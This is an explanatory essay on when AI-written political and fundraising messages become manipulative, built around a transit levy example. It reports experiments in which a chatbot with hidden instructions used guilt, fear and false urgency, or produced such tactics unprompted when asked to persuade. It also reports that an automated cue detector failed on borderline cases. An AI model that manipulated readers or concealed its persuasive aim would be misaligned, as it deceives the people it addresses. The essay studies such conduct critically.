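The assistant can often avoid settling these disputes. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, suggests that for many practical purposes people should identify the feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. The volunteer can print the yearly and ten-year cost beside the daily figure, replace the warning with the agency's forecast of service cuts, and end with "Most people in this neighbourhood support the levy". These changes remove most of the objections to the leaflet's text, and it still argues for a Yes vote. Rewording the leaflet cannot resolve the objection to the mailing list.

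The volunteer might reply that later buses would do enough good to justify one frightening line. Many philosophers accept this kind of argument in extreme cases, such as when an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. But the No volunteer may believe just as firmly that defeating the levy would spare pensioners real hardship. The assistant would have to decide how the city ought to vote before it could accept the excuse from either of them.

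### The defence of rhetoric

All four accounts can make persuasion look slightly disreputable, as if the ideal leaflet would contain only figures. A review of Bryan Garsten's *Saving Persuasion* in Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2007) traces this suspicion back at least to the charge in Plato's *Gorgias* that rhetoric is a technique without content.

Aristotle took a kinder view of rhetoric. His *Rhetoric* lists three means of persuasion: the speaker's character, the audience's emotions and the argument itself. Amélie Rorty (2011) points out that Aristotle's person of practical wisdom takes part in public life and has to be good at finding the right words for it. Garsten (2013), in *Rhetoric and Human Separateness in Aristotle*, starts from Aristotle's remark that people who don't trust themselves on important matters take advice from others. They still judge that advice for themselves. But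 in the same work Aristotle also criticizes speakers who work a jury up into anger or pity, and compares this to bending a ruler before using it.

Bryan Garsten argues in *Drawing upon Judgment* and the rest of *Saving Persuasion* that the parts of rhetoric that look most dangerous, such as appeals to emotion, religious values and the loyalties of a particular community, can also draw out citizens' capacity for good judgment. On this view, people judge best about things they already care about, so a speaker who ignores those things gives them little to judge with. Garsten thinks a politics of partiality and passion can produce more deliberation than one that aims at detached consensus.

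In the levy case, the nurse knows what forty minutes at that stop is like in January, which the agency's budget leaves out. A widow on a fixed income who opposes the tax knows what it is like to open a bill she can't pay. An assistant that reduced both leaflets to figures would remove this information along with the feeling, and would favour people who already write like budget analysts. The encyclopedia reports a related complaint by Sarah Skwire, who suspects that critics call advertising manipulative partly because ordinary people make choices the critics think foolish. An assistant that treats a popular slogan as evidence of manipulation may be making the same mistake.

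Susser and colleagues, by contrast, would tolerate less interference with people's decisions in politics than in shopping. The two positions are easier to combine than they look, because Garsten defends speeches that people can hear and answer, while Susser and colleagues object to influence that people cannot see. The nurse's story is acceptable on either view. The hard cases are open appeals to a feeling the facts don't support. Garsten's defence is less useful to an assistant in these cases, because it explains why passion belongs in politics but not how to tell when a particular passion is misplaced.

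### The reader outside the conversation

Aristotle had in mind an assembly where the speaker faced the audience and an opponent could speak next. Campaign messages written with an assistant reach people under different conditions. Someone who asks a chatbot to talk them out of smoking has invited the persuasion, can argue with it and can end it. The levy volunteer wants a text that will persuade 30,000 other people, who are not in the conversation and have not agreed to be persuaded. A reader who doubts the 25-cent figure has nobody to ask, and even the volunteer may not know the answer, because they didn't work out the figure themselves.

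Leaflets aren't manipulative merely because voters are absent from the conversation and never consent to them. It would be strange to require campaigns to get permission before addressing the public. Readers also know what a campaign leaflet is, can throw it away, and will probably get one from the other side. But the voters' absence means that the volunteer can't excuse a doubtful line for them. If the volunteer wants a frightening pep talk for their own use, their consent counts for a lot, but they can't consent to one on behalf of the people on the mailing list. The volunteer is also the only person who tells the assistant whether the draft is any good, and a volunteer who wants to win has little reason to complain that it is too strong.

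Mass messaging also makes it harder to tie manipulation to intention. If the Yes campaign tests ten versions of a text and keeps the one that raises support the most, a misleading version may win without anyone having chosen to mislead. The encyclopedia discusses whether an algorithm manipulates people if it similarly selects whatever gets more of them to vote for a candidate. Michael Klenk argues that using a method without caring whether it shows people any real reasons can be manipulation. By that standard, the fault lies in choosing by results alone, and a campaign can largely avoid it by having someone check all ten versions before the test.

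*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) counts campaign text that a person uses word for word as a form of AI persuasion, but excludes general information about how persuasion or manipulation works. An assistant that followed this distinction could explain to the volunteer why guilt appeals sometimes succeed but decline to write one for the leaflet.

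### Google DeepMind's categories

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted definitions that developers could build tests on. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe or do, works by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, and is likely to make people's decision-making worse. They also separate harm done by the process of influence from harm done by its outcome. Outcomes are hard to judge in advance, since advice to count calories can help one person and injure another. The distinction is useful in political work, because an assistant that judged a leaflet about a levy by its outcome would need a view on whether the levy should pass.

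One paper draws on the research literature and workshops with academics to identify six mechanisms of AI persuasion and rank them by their risk of process harm. Deception and openly manipulative strategies, such as fearmongering, scapegoating and threats, rank highest. Building rapport, seeming human and changing how choices are presented, such as framing a cost as 25 cents a day, rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest. Telling a hurried traveller about a train's speed and an environmentally minded one about its emissions gives each a relevant reason to choose it over a car. But personalisation can also make other tactics more effective, for instance by directing fearmongering at an anxious person, as the Yes campaign would do by sending the warning about spring to its mailing list. The paper presents the ranking as inexact and open to challenge.

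Two years later, some of the same researchers ran the experiments in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India for nine studies on public policy, finance and health. The 3,603 policy participants rated from 0 to 100 their support for a proposal, such as letting police use live facial recognition in public. Some then read cards with six arguments for one side. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had hidden instructions to win them over to one side. The researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics in one version, while in the other they gave it only the aim and told it not to deceive or invent misinformation.

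Another model then searched each reply for eight cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, meaning exaggerated or invented dangers
- othering and maligning, which includes unfair blame
- doubt about the people and institutions around the user
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When the researchers asked for manipulation, 30.3 percent of replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8 percent when they gave only the aim. In separate simulated conversations, where a model played the participant, the rate was 1.9 percent when the chatbot was only helping with the decision and 22.3 percent when it was told to argue for a side. An instruction to persuade can therefore produce manipulative tactics that nobody asked for, which is a reason to reread a leaflet even when the request for it was innocent.

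The extra tactics added little persuasion on policy questions. Among participants who started on the opposite side, about 31 percent crossed the midpoint after reading the cards, 46 percent after talking to a chatbot given only the aim, and 49 percent after talking to one also instructed to manipulate. The difference between the two chatbots could be due to chance. Within conversations, some cues correlated with more persuasion and others with less. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate did improve some results. For political messages, the tactics added about as little as fabricated facts did in Hackenburg and colleagues' study, so someone has to read a text to tell whether it is manipulative.

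That reading is hard to automate. On clear examples, the model that searched for cues agreed with expert labels about 95 percent of the time. On borderline cases, its accuracy against human raters fell to 57 percent, and agreement between experts and the model was only slightly better than chance. The eight cues also leave out concealment. Both chatbots hid their aim, and participants in the policy study still leaned towards agreeing that the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective view, with average ratings of 3.7 and 3.5 out of 5. Susser and colleagues would have grounds to call both chatbots manipulative, whatever tactics they used.

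Akbulut and colleagues studied a model that does the persuading itself, not one that writes material for somebody else's campaign. A developer who wanted to check leaflets for the same cues would have to adapt them, because some also describe a good deal of legitimate politics. If the No leaflet says that the transit agency's last two projects ran over budget, it raises doubts about information from an institution, which is close to the definition of one of the cues. The Yes leaflet, which repeats the agency's figures unchecked, would pass. A grader that applied the list mechanically would mark down whichever campaign criticised the authorities, producing a partisan skew. To avoid that, the grader would have to check whether the two projects did run over budget.

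## Fear, anger and urgency in political messages

Akbulut and colleagues searched for eight cues, three of which (guilt, exaggerated fear and false urgency) appeal to a reader's emotions. For the reasons Garsten gives, an assistant can't simply remove emotion from politics, so it has to distinguish a frightening leaflet that informs people from one that misleads them. Experiments suggest that fear makes people pay closer attention to whatever the message points to, which helps them only if the danger is real.

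### What fear and enthusiasm do to voters

Brader (2005), in *Striking a Responsive Chord*, varied the emotion in a campaign advert without changing its words. Brader ran the experiments in Massachusetts in the summer of 1998, while two Democrats competed for the nomination for governor. Brader told 286 residents that the study was about what people learn from television news, then showed them half of a local news programme with an advert in the break. Some heard a hopeful script over plain pictures of towns and public buildings. Others heard the same script with uplifting music and warm, colourful pictures of children. Two other adverts used a gloomy script, one with the same plain pictures and the other with discordant music and grainy images of violence and drug use.

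The table shows how much the added music and images changed each result, in percentage points.

| | Uplifting music and images | Frightening music and images |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely intended to vote | +29 | +8 (may be chance) |
| Kept the same preference | +16 | −8 (may be chance) |
| Moved to the advert's sponsor | −10 (may be chance) | +26 |
| Recalled a related news story | −13 (may be chance) | +21 |

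Enthusiasm made people more eager to vote and more settled in the choice they already had, while fear made them reconsider it. In Brader's model of viewers' choices, their earlier preferences had 21 percent of the weight after the plain gloomy advert and 2 percent after the frightening one, while their views of the candidates' policies and character counted for much more. Brader takes his explanation from the political scientist George Marcus and colleagues, who argue that people rely on habit while things go well, and that anxiety interrupts the habit and prompts them to look for information.

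Brader argues that this can be good for democracy. But the news story the frightened viewers remembered was about schools, one of the subjects the advert had raised, so the campaign had steered their attention.

The effects are too large to expect in a real campaign. Only 118 people took part in the fear experiment, so the 26-point gain could plausibly be anything from about 10 to 42. Just 30 percent of Brader's participants could name a preferred candidate beforehand, party labels didn't distinguish the two candidates, and Brader asked for opinions straight afterwards. The presidential adverts that Coppock and colleagues tested moved vote choice by less than a point. Brader's experiments are better evidence that the two emotions have different effects than of how large those effects are. According to the publisher's summary of Brader's later book, emotional appeals sway politically informed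 citizens more easily than less involved ones.

Researchers have tested fear appeals for six decades, often to promote healthier behaviour. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 27,372 people. Messages that depicted a danger shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, which puts the typical recipient ahead of about 61 percent of the comparison group. The effect was larger when the message stressed that the danger was serious and could happen to the recipients, and when it assured them that they could do something about it or that doing so would work. Messages that asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, also had a larger effect than those that asked for a lasting habit, which is relevant to campaigns because voting is a single act.

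Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. However, they measured only how people responded to the danger and the recommended action, so a reader who followed the advice but stopped trusting the sender would still count as a success.

In the AI experiments, chatbots became little or no more persuasive on policy when they used manipulative tactics (Akbulut and colleagues) or moral appeals (Hackenburg and colleagues), which gives campaigns less reason to use fear. But neither experiment isolates the effect of emotion, because the model's arguments could change along with its tone. Researchers could now repeat Brader's design cheaply by having an assistant write calm and alarmed versions of the same facts and showing each to a random half of the sample.

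### When a feeling fits the facts

Noggle considers it a form of trickery to stir up emotions that don't fit the situation, and an assistant can use that idea to test drafts. An emotion fits when the claims in the message are true and warrant that emotion at roughly that strength. Fear requires a danger, anger requires a wrong that somebody did, and urgency requires something that will soon change. The warning that the buses will stop by spring fails the test because nothing supports it. Other drafts contain no false statements and are harder to judge.

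Suppose the No campaign wants to open its leaflet with "This tax could cost you your home." That is possible because the county can foreclose on owners who don't pay property tax, and last year it foreclosed on three of the city's 40,000 homes. Losing a home is frightening, so fear is the right kind of emotion, but the sentence suggests a far greater chance than 3 in 40,000. It also omits what voters need to know, which is how much the levy would add to that chance. In Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis, fear appeals worked better when the danger looked severe and likely, so writers are tempted to exaggerate both. An assistant can suggest printing the foreclosure figure or replacing foreclosure with a more common hardship.

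An unlikely danger can still deserve fear. If an engineer reported that a bridge on a bus route had a 1 in 500 chance of collapsing each year, a campaign to repair it could fairly use that risk to frighten people.

The nurse in the Yes leaflet waits forty minutes for a bus. If most night riders wait twelve, the story is still true and sympathy for the nurse still fits, but readers may think forty minutes is typical of the whole network. Whether that matters depends on what the campaign uses the story to support. If the levy would add buses on the nurse's route, the worst-served stop is a fair example of what the money would fix. If the leaflet calls the entire system broken, it should also say that most night riders wait twelve minutes. The No campaign has the same problem if it tells the story of a widow whose tax would rise by $400 a year when the typical household would pay $90.

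Brader's experiments did not cover anger, which Emotion Researcher's *The Use and Consequences of Emotions in Politics* lists with fear and enthusiasm among the most popular emotional appeals in advertising. An appeal to anger needs someone to blame as well as a harm. If the transit board raised its own pay in the month it cut the night routes, the No campaign can fairly invite anger at the board, because its members made both decisions. "Newcomers are voting themselves free rides on your money" is unfair because it blames everyone who has moved to the city, even if a few newcomers said something like it at a public meeting. An assistant can check such a line by replacing the group's name with a description of the people who did what the line complains about. "The seven board members who voted for the raise" works just as well as "the board", but "four people who spoke at a meeting" leaves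 no reason to be angry at the other newcomers.

### Urgency and older donors

Campaigns also use these emotions to raise money. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails* (Mathur et al., 2023) analysed more than 300,000 emails that over 3,000 American campaigns and organisations sent during the 2020 election cycle, and measured six tactics for getting people to open them. Three deceive through the layout of the inbox: obscuring the sender's name, making the email look like part of an ongoing conversation, and putting "Re:" or "Fwd:" in front of a new message. The median active sender used these three in 5 percent of emails, and used sensational wording, urgency or teasers that hold back the point in 37 percent.

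The 37 percent includes emails with truthful deadlines as well as invented ones, since "Only hours left" is a fair subject line on the last evening before the polls close. But Mathur and colleagues also describe misleading claims inside the emails, including promises to match donations, and found that senders refined their tactics by testing versions against each other. An early version of the study found surveys that seemed to require a donation before people could submit their answers, according to MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds* (2020).

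The Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica received a text promising that Taylor Swift would match a donation eight times over. In KQED's *Inside the Democrats' Campaign Spam Machine*, Bonica says that matching thousands of donors' gifts this way would almost certainly break campaign finance limits, and that a group advertising a match may just be moving its own money around. American law does not cap gifts to ballot measure committees in the same way, so a real match for the levy is possible. An assistant should ask about the match before assuming the claim is false.

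Some recipients can't recognise these messages as fundraising appeals. In Wolf's *Behind CNN's investigation on deceptive political fundraising* (2024), the reporters recall that the first donor they reached was a man in his eighties who had given more than $400,000 to Donald Trump and other Republicans. The man's son said his father had dementia and had drained his retirement savings. The Independent describes a 78-year-old woman who limited her showers to save money and had unknowingly given $200,000 to Democratic groups. Federal authorities have received more than 1,000 reports about such fundraising, according to Longreads' *How Elderly Dementia Patients Are Unwittingly Fueling Political Campaigns* (2024). One concerned an 81-year-old who believed he was in personal contact with Trump.

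Pre-checked boxes that made a single donation recurring caused some of the harm. The reporters also told Wolf that many of these donors were lonely, and that a message like "Thank you, patriot!" gave them a sense of belonging. Both parties used such methods, though the reporters found Republican messages more aggressive and misleading. CNN sought out the biggest elderly donors, so its cases show how severe the harm can be but not how common it is.

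In *Hook and Squeeze*, Bonica (2026) studied Democratic fundraising by matching more than 300 million donations to voter records, and identified 145 "spam PACs", political committees that raise money through a flood of messages and spend much of it on more fundraising. About 138,000 people, with an average age of 75, had each given to these committees at least a hundred times. Together they supplied almost half of the $1.4 billion the committees had raised since 2017. The fundraising firm Mothership Strategies answered that older Americans are more engaged in politics and have more money to give. Bonica replied that fundraisers don't have to target older people, because they can send a panicky message to a million people and see who responds.

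Bonica, a self-described lifelong Democrat, published the investigation independently after The New York Times dropped it and a deal with The Bulwark fell through. More seriously, he used old and very frequent donors as two of the signs of a spam PAC, so his definition builds in some of the result. The figures for House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries avoid that circularity. The average age of his donors rose from 54 in the 2018 cycle to 73 in the 2026 cycle, and his campaign paid more than $6 million to one of the high-volume firms. But he also became leader in those years, and donation records can't show which words led anyone to give.

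An assistant that helps a campaign test its fundraising texts should still take seriously the possibility that some donors are confused. If the campaign keeps whichever version raises the most money, that version may have won because a few confused people gave twenty times. Counting separate donors, refund requests and complaints as well as dollars would help to reveal this.

### Rewriting one fundraising text

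A typical email quoted in Sullivan's *How campaigns use manipulative tricks to convince you to open their emails* (2020) combines a midnight deadline with a triple match. The Yes volunteer has seen plenty like it and asks an assistant to sharpen this text:

> FINAL NOTICE: Your Transit Defender status EXPIRES at midnight! Night buses are FINISHED unless you step up. All gifts 5X MATCHED for the next 3 hours. Don't abandon our nurses. Rush $15 now.

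The assistant asks what happens at midnight and who is matching the gifts. Nothing happens at midnight, and there is no matching donor. The campaign does need $6,000 to print and mail its leaflet to 12,000 homes. It is $2,100 short, and the printer wants payment by Friday afternoon. That is enough for an honest version:

> Dana finishes work at the hospital at 11 p.m. and waits 40 minutes in the dark for a bus. The transit levy would pay for later buses. We're $2,100 short of mailing Dana's story to 12,000 homes, and the printer needs payment by 5 p.m. Friday. $15 covers 30 homes. Will you chip in? Yes on Transit. Reply STOP to opt out.

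The new text still has a person in a bad situation and a reason to hurry, and it gives the reader something useful to do. It drops the "status" because the campaign has no membership programme. ActBlue's *Protecting the Movement* (2026) describes what the Democratic fundraising platform expects a real membership programme to include, such as events, exclusive content or tangible benefits. The new text also drops "Don't abandon our nurses", because someone who doesn't give $15 hasn't abandoned anybody and has no reason to feel guilty.

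If a local shop owner had promised to match gifts up to $1,000, the assistant could add the offer with the owner's name and the limit. It should first ask whether the owner will give the full $1,000 regardless, because a reader's gift would then bring in nothing extra from the owner.

Real campaigns send plainer appeals. Midwest Values PAC's *Wow! It really does work!* told readers that the group was $4,381 short of a $10,000 goal and worked out how much ten or a hundred people would each have to give. According to the email, the previous plain request brought in thousands of donors, but without a comparison group this is weak evidence that plain requests raise more. The email also kept a midnight deadline, which is a weaker reason to hurry than the printer's deadline because the group chose it.

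The honest text may well raise less that evening. In Bonica's data, about a fifth of Democratic congressional candidates hired the high-volume firms, and they took in $570 million from the most frequent spam PAC donors. All the other candidates together took in $37 million from those donors. Bonica thinks the approach hurts the party more than it helps in the long run because it drives other supporters away, which is plausible but harder to measure. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) warns that criminals use AI to impersonate campaigns. Donors will find the fakes harder to spot if real campaigns write the same way, which gives honest campaigns another reason to avoid the style.

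### Judging the message without judging the cause

The person or model deciding whether an emotion fits may have political leanings. A grader who regards climate change as an emergency may accept "our last chance to save the buses" and mark down "this tax will finish Main Street", while one who thinks taxes are already too high may do the reverse. Facts alone can't settle how angry a homeowner should be about paying $900 over ten years, because the answer depends partly on what people think they owe their neighbours. An assistant could therefore use the fit test as a respectable excuse for toning down whichever side it disagrees with.

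This is a good objection to policing the degree of an emotion, but the worst fundraising texts can be faulted more simply for making false claims about matching donors or midnight deadlines. ActBlue's account use policy (2026) bans false or unsubstantiated claims in fundraising texts and emails, including fake voting records, expiring memberships that never existed and unverified matches. A group that advertises a match must produce documents on request. ActBlue is openly partisan and bars Republican candidates, but a Republican platform could adopt the same rules unchanged.

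Rules like these still need enforcement. ActBlue's *Our Progress on Account Use Policy Enforcement* reports that the company removed 16 groups and brought 44 into compliance. But by Bonica's count, donations to spam PACs in the four months after the company tightened its rules were 33 percent higher than in the same months of 2023. An assistant can catch a false promise to match donations while somebody is still drafting the text.

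The assistant can also decline to write a message when it knows the recipients are vulnerable. If a volunteer asks for a guilt-laden text to people over 80 who gave more than twenty times last month, the assistant can refuse without taking a position on the campaign's policies. Stopping such messages need not conflict with free speech. Brookings' *The First Amendment can help stop dark patterns in campaign fundraising* accepts the Supreme Court's view that political money is a form of speech as its starting point, and argues that curbing manipulative fundraising tactics protects the donor's speech.

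An assistant does better to give an opinion on how strong the wording should be than to enforce one. It can tell the No volunteer that "finish Main Street" is stronger than a $90 tax seems to support, and suggest using a shopkeeper's own figures instead. If the volunteer prefers the original line, the assistant can leave it in, provided it would do the same for the other side's "our last chance to save the buses".

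## Tailoring messages to groups and individuals

The Yes campaign can send the same leaflet to every home or write different versions for different readers. Experiments so far give only modest support to the worry that tailored messages let strangers use people's private weaknesses against them. Matching a message to a broad group sometimes makes it more persuasive, but adding more personal detail has usually helped little. Targeting also raises problems of privacy and fairness, even when it works badly.

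### How a campaign targets voters

Campaigns need data to target their messages. An American campaign can usually get a voter file, which lists registered voters, their addresses and the elections they voted in. Volunteers add what people told them at the door, and the campaign may buy consumer data. Campaigns can target areas as well as individuals. *The Complexities of AI for Social Good* describes a Dutch foundation, hired by more than 70 political parties, that combined poll results with municipal data to work out where supporters and potential supporters lived.

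The campaign then uses a statistical model, trained on data from the voters canvassers have met, to estimate how likely everyone else is to vote and to support the levy. Similar models can guess at more private traits. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) cites research in which software judged people's personalities from 300 Facebook likes more accurately than their spouses did. Language models can infer political preferences from a single tweet, according to *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024).

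The campaign uses these estimates to sort people into groups. It usually drops those who are almost certain to vote for or against it, and divides the rest by whatever seems likely to matter, such as renting near a bus line or owning a home and driving to work. It can then test several messages on each group and keep the best, or ask a writer to guess what will work. Guessing takes much less work with language models. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) explains that software could already estimate people's psychological traits from their online behaviour, but a person still had to write each version of a message.

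The campaign delivers the messages by post, by text or through paid online adverts. Online platforms' software then selects which eligible users see an advert, so a campaign that asks for all renters may reach mostly young ones. In MIT News' *Study*, David Rand says targeting is harder in politics than in business partly because a shop soon learns who bought something and can adjust, while a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted.

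### From a translation to a guess about personality

"Tailor this to my audience" can mean very different things, which the table orders by how much the campaign has to know about the reader.

| Form of tailoring | Example from the levy | What the campaign must know |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The leaflet in Spanish | Which languages people in the area read |
| Local facts | The new time of the last bus on Route 4 | Which streets the route serves |
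| Practical interests | Late buses for hospital staff, customers for shopkeepers | Where people work |
| Demographic appeals | "Parents like you are voting yes" | Age, sex, family or ethnicity |
| Values | Loyalty to the town for some readers, fairness for others | Political or moral outlook, usually a guess |
| Personality | Talk of new places for curious people, of routine for cautious ones | A personality test, or a guess |
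| Insecurity | Warnings about dark stops for people who live alone and fear crime | Private fears, almost always a guess |

Towards the bottom of the table, the data are more personal and the message has less to do with the levy. Someone who lives on Route 4 learns something useful from the new timetable, but a curious person learns nothing extra from a leaflet about new places.

Demographic appeals can be fair or unfair. "People over 65 will ride free" gives older readers relevant information, if the levy pays for it. "People your age can't afford another tax" only uses their age to guess at their finances. Appeals to values can also be fair. Matz and colleagues asked ChatGPT for speeches about climate change, and a voter could hear the loyalty and fairness versions without finding a contradiction. The loyalty version included the phrase "standing up for the people and places that you love",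 and the fairness version focused on the harm to poorer communities.

The mailing list that the Yes campaign built from people's purchases belongs in the last row.

### When targeting pays

A campaign gains from targeting only if several messages do better than its best single one:

gain from targeting = average effect when each group gets its best message − average effect of the best single message

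Suppose the Yes campaign has two groups of equal size, renters and homeowners. Message A is about late buses and message B is about traffic. The figures are percentage points of added support.

| | Renters | Homeowners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Message B | 1 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Each group's best message | 3 | 2.5 | 2.75 |

If everyone gets message A, support rises by 2 points. If renters get A and homeowners get B, it rises by 2.75, so targeting adds 0.75 points, or 75 supporters among 10,000 voters.

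Targeting helps here because the two groups respond best to different messages. If message B moved homeowners by only 0.9 points, A would be better for both groups and targeting would add nothing, even though A would still move renters three times as much as homeowners. Harukawa (2021) points out that the adverts Coppock and colleagues tested had similar effects on different kinds of people, which seems to leave little to gain from targeting.

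Sorting mistakes also reduce the gain. In the example, anyone who gets the wrong message moves by only 1 point. If the campaign sorts a share *p* of people correctly, the average effect is 2.75*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 1.75*p*. That beats sending message A to everyone only when *p* is above 57 percent. At 70 percent accuracy, the gain is about 0.23 points, compared with 0.75 with perfect sorting.

The campaign must also find out which message suits which group. A simple test that could reliably detect differences of 2 points among renters and 1.5 points among homeowners would need about 54,000 people in a city where 100,000 will vote. A local campaign will nearly always have to guess or borrow results from elsewhere.

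### What the experiments found

Ben Tappin, Rand and colleagues came closest to measuring how much tailoring adds, in a 2023 paper that MIT News describes. In 2022 they showed video adverts to more than 23,000 people, some for an immigration bill and some for a universal basic income, and used the results to train a model to predict which advert would work best on whom. In a second round, more than 5,000 participants saw the advert that had done best overall, a random advert, or the one the model predicted would work best on them. Matching adverts to one characteristic, such as party, could be 70 percent more effective than showing everybody the best single advert. Matching them to several characteristics at once was no more effective than matching them to one.

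A 70 percent improvement would turn a 2-point effect into one of 3.4 points, which any campaign would want. But the advantage varied a lot between the two policies, and it was smaller when the researchers simulated a less common type of campaign. The researchers also had to run a test on 23,000 people to achieve it.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten details such as age, religion, occupation and party. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read a 200-word argument by GPT-4 on one of four issues. Some arguments were tailored to between one and nine of the reader's details, some were tailored to details that weren't the reader's, and some were written without any personal information.

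| Issue | No personal details | Correct details | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The figures are points of added support compared with the control group. On China and NATO, the untailored message was clearly more persuasive than the correctly tailored one. The average difference could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that tailoring didn't help. Tailoring to nine details worked no better than tailoring to one, and no single detail stood out. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the best arguments may be the same for everyone, that GPT-4 may not know what particular groups think, or that its training may lead it to write for a stereotype of each group.

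Two other teams tailored messages to personality or values and reported more success. Simchon and colleagues asked British participants to rate the persuasiveness of ten political adverts from 1 to 5. The researchers had scored each advert for how well it would suit people high in openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for novelty. Participants gave slightly higher ratings to adverts that matched their own level of openness. The effect also appeared when ChatGPT had rewritten the adverts for more or less open readers, but it was less than half as large. With the older GPT-3, the effect narrowly missed statistical significance.

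Simchon and colleagues calculate that perfect matching would push 2,490 more people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of the rating scale than a typical mismatch would. They count these people as persuaded, but a person can rate an advert as persuasive without changing their opinion. Stafford replotted the data in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor* and found that ratings differed far more from one advert to another than between matched and mismatched adverts. A campaign with limited time would do better to look for a stronger advert than to personalise a weak one.

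Matz and colleagues ran seven small studies with 1,788 participants. People tended to prefer phone and sneaker adverts that ChatGPT had written for their level of openness or extraversion, but matching on agreeableness never worked. For climate speeches, matching worked on three of the five moral values tested. In one study, participants said they would give slightly more to politicians whose speeches suited their ideology, about $2 out of a possible $100 for a typical difference in outlook. But when each of 320 people saw only one climate speech, as a voter usually would, matching improved their ratings of the speech but made no detectable difference to how much they would donate.

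Personal details might be more useful in a conversation, where the persuader can build on them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) put 900 people into ten-minute written debates with either GPT-4 or another person. Some of these opponents received the participant's age, sex, ethnicity, education, employment and party. Compared with debates between two people, the odds of ending closer to the opponent's view were 81 percent higher against GPT-4 with personal details and 22 percent higher against GPT-4 without them, though the smaller increase could be due to chance.

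The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with its opponent's details than without them. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The correct estimate is that the details raised the odds by 49 percent, with a plausible range from a 3 percent fall to a 128 percent rise. Personalisation may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. People did no better when they had these details, and the style of GPT-4's arguments hardly changed when it had them.

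Later work is also inconclusive. In the much larger study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, personal information added less than half a point. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised appeals brought in larger donations than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals personalised for the wrong sort of person did worse than generic ones, so a campaign with poor data can do worse by tailoring its messages.

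### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers compare tailored messages with different things. In the levy example, the right message moves people by 2.75 points and the wrong one by 1. A study that compared only those two groups would report an advantage of 1.75 points, although the campaign gains only 0.75 over sending message A to everyone. This comparison can mislead, as in Hackenburg and Margetts' results for NATO, where correct tailoring beat wrong tailoring by 4.7 points but the plain message beat both. Simchon and colleagues compared better matches with worse ones. Matz and colleagues did the same in their political studies, and used generic adverts only for sneakers and a weekend in Rome.

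*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports three experiments on political chatbots that personalised their answers. A later analysis of these experiments identified personalisation as the most effective strategy, but the advantage did not hold up in a fourth experiment that included a group given unpersonalised answers.

Researchers also measure different outcomes. Simchon and colleagues defend their persuasiveness ratings by citing a real but loose correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats rated persuasiveness and opinion change as separate outcomes, partly because people's trust in a chatbot changed in earlier studies without a consistent change in how much they gave to charity.

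Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz have argued that demographic details are too crude and that tailoring needs richer psychological information. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answer that party, age and race strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can obtain this information. This reply is convincing for the levy volunteers, who have people's addresses and ages but not their personality test results. It is less reassuring about a chatbot that has talked with someone every day for a year, because none of these experiments gave a model that much knowledge of a person.

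The studies also provide almost no evidence about the top of the table. Hackenburg and Margetts recruited only people whose first language was English, so they could not have measured how much a translation helps someone who can't read the original. An assistant can tell the Yes volunteer that a Spanish leaflet and the right bus times are worth the effort, and that a version for anxious introverts probably isn't.

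### Arguments over targeting

Privacy is the most obvious objection. People who gave a shop their address for a delivery didn't expect a campaign to work out from their purchases that they live alone. A wrong guess can also hurt, such as when a leaflet for bereaved people reaches someone whose husband is alive. Campaigns can avoid some of this by telling an assistant about groups instead of individuals. The assistant can write for renters near Route 4 without seeing any names, so the campaign has no reason to upload its voter file to another company.

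Tailoring also makes it easier to promise different things to different people. The levy would raise roughly $3.6 million a year from the city's 40,000 homes. Suppose the Yes campaign promises hospital staff late buses that cost $2.2 million a year, and students weekend buses that cost $1.9 million. The levy could pay for either promise, but not for both, which together cost $4.1 million. Someone who reads only one leaflet can't notice the problem, and neither can an assistant that drafts the leaflets in separate conversations. If one conversation covers both, the assistant should add up the costs.

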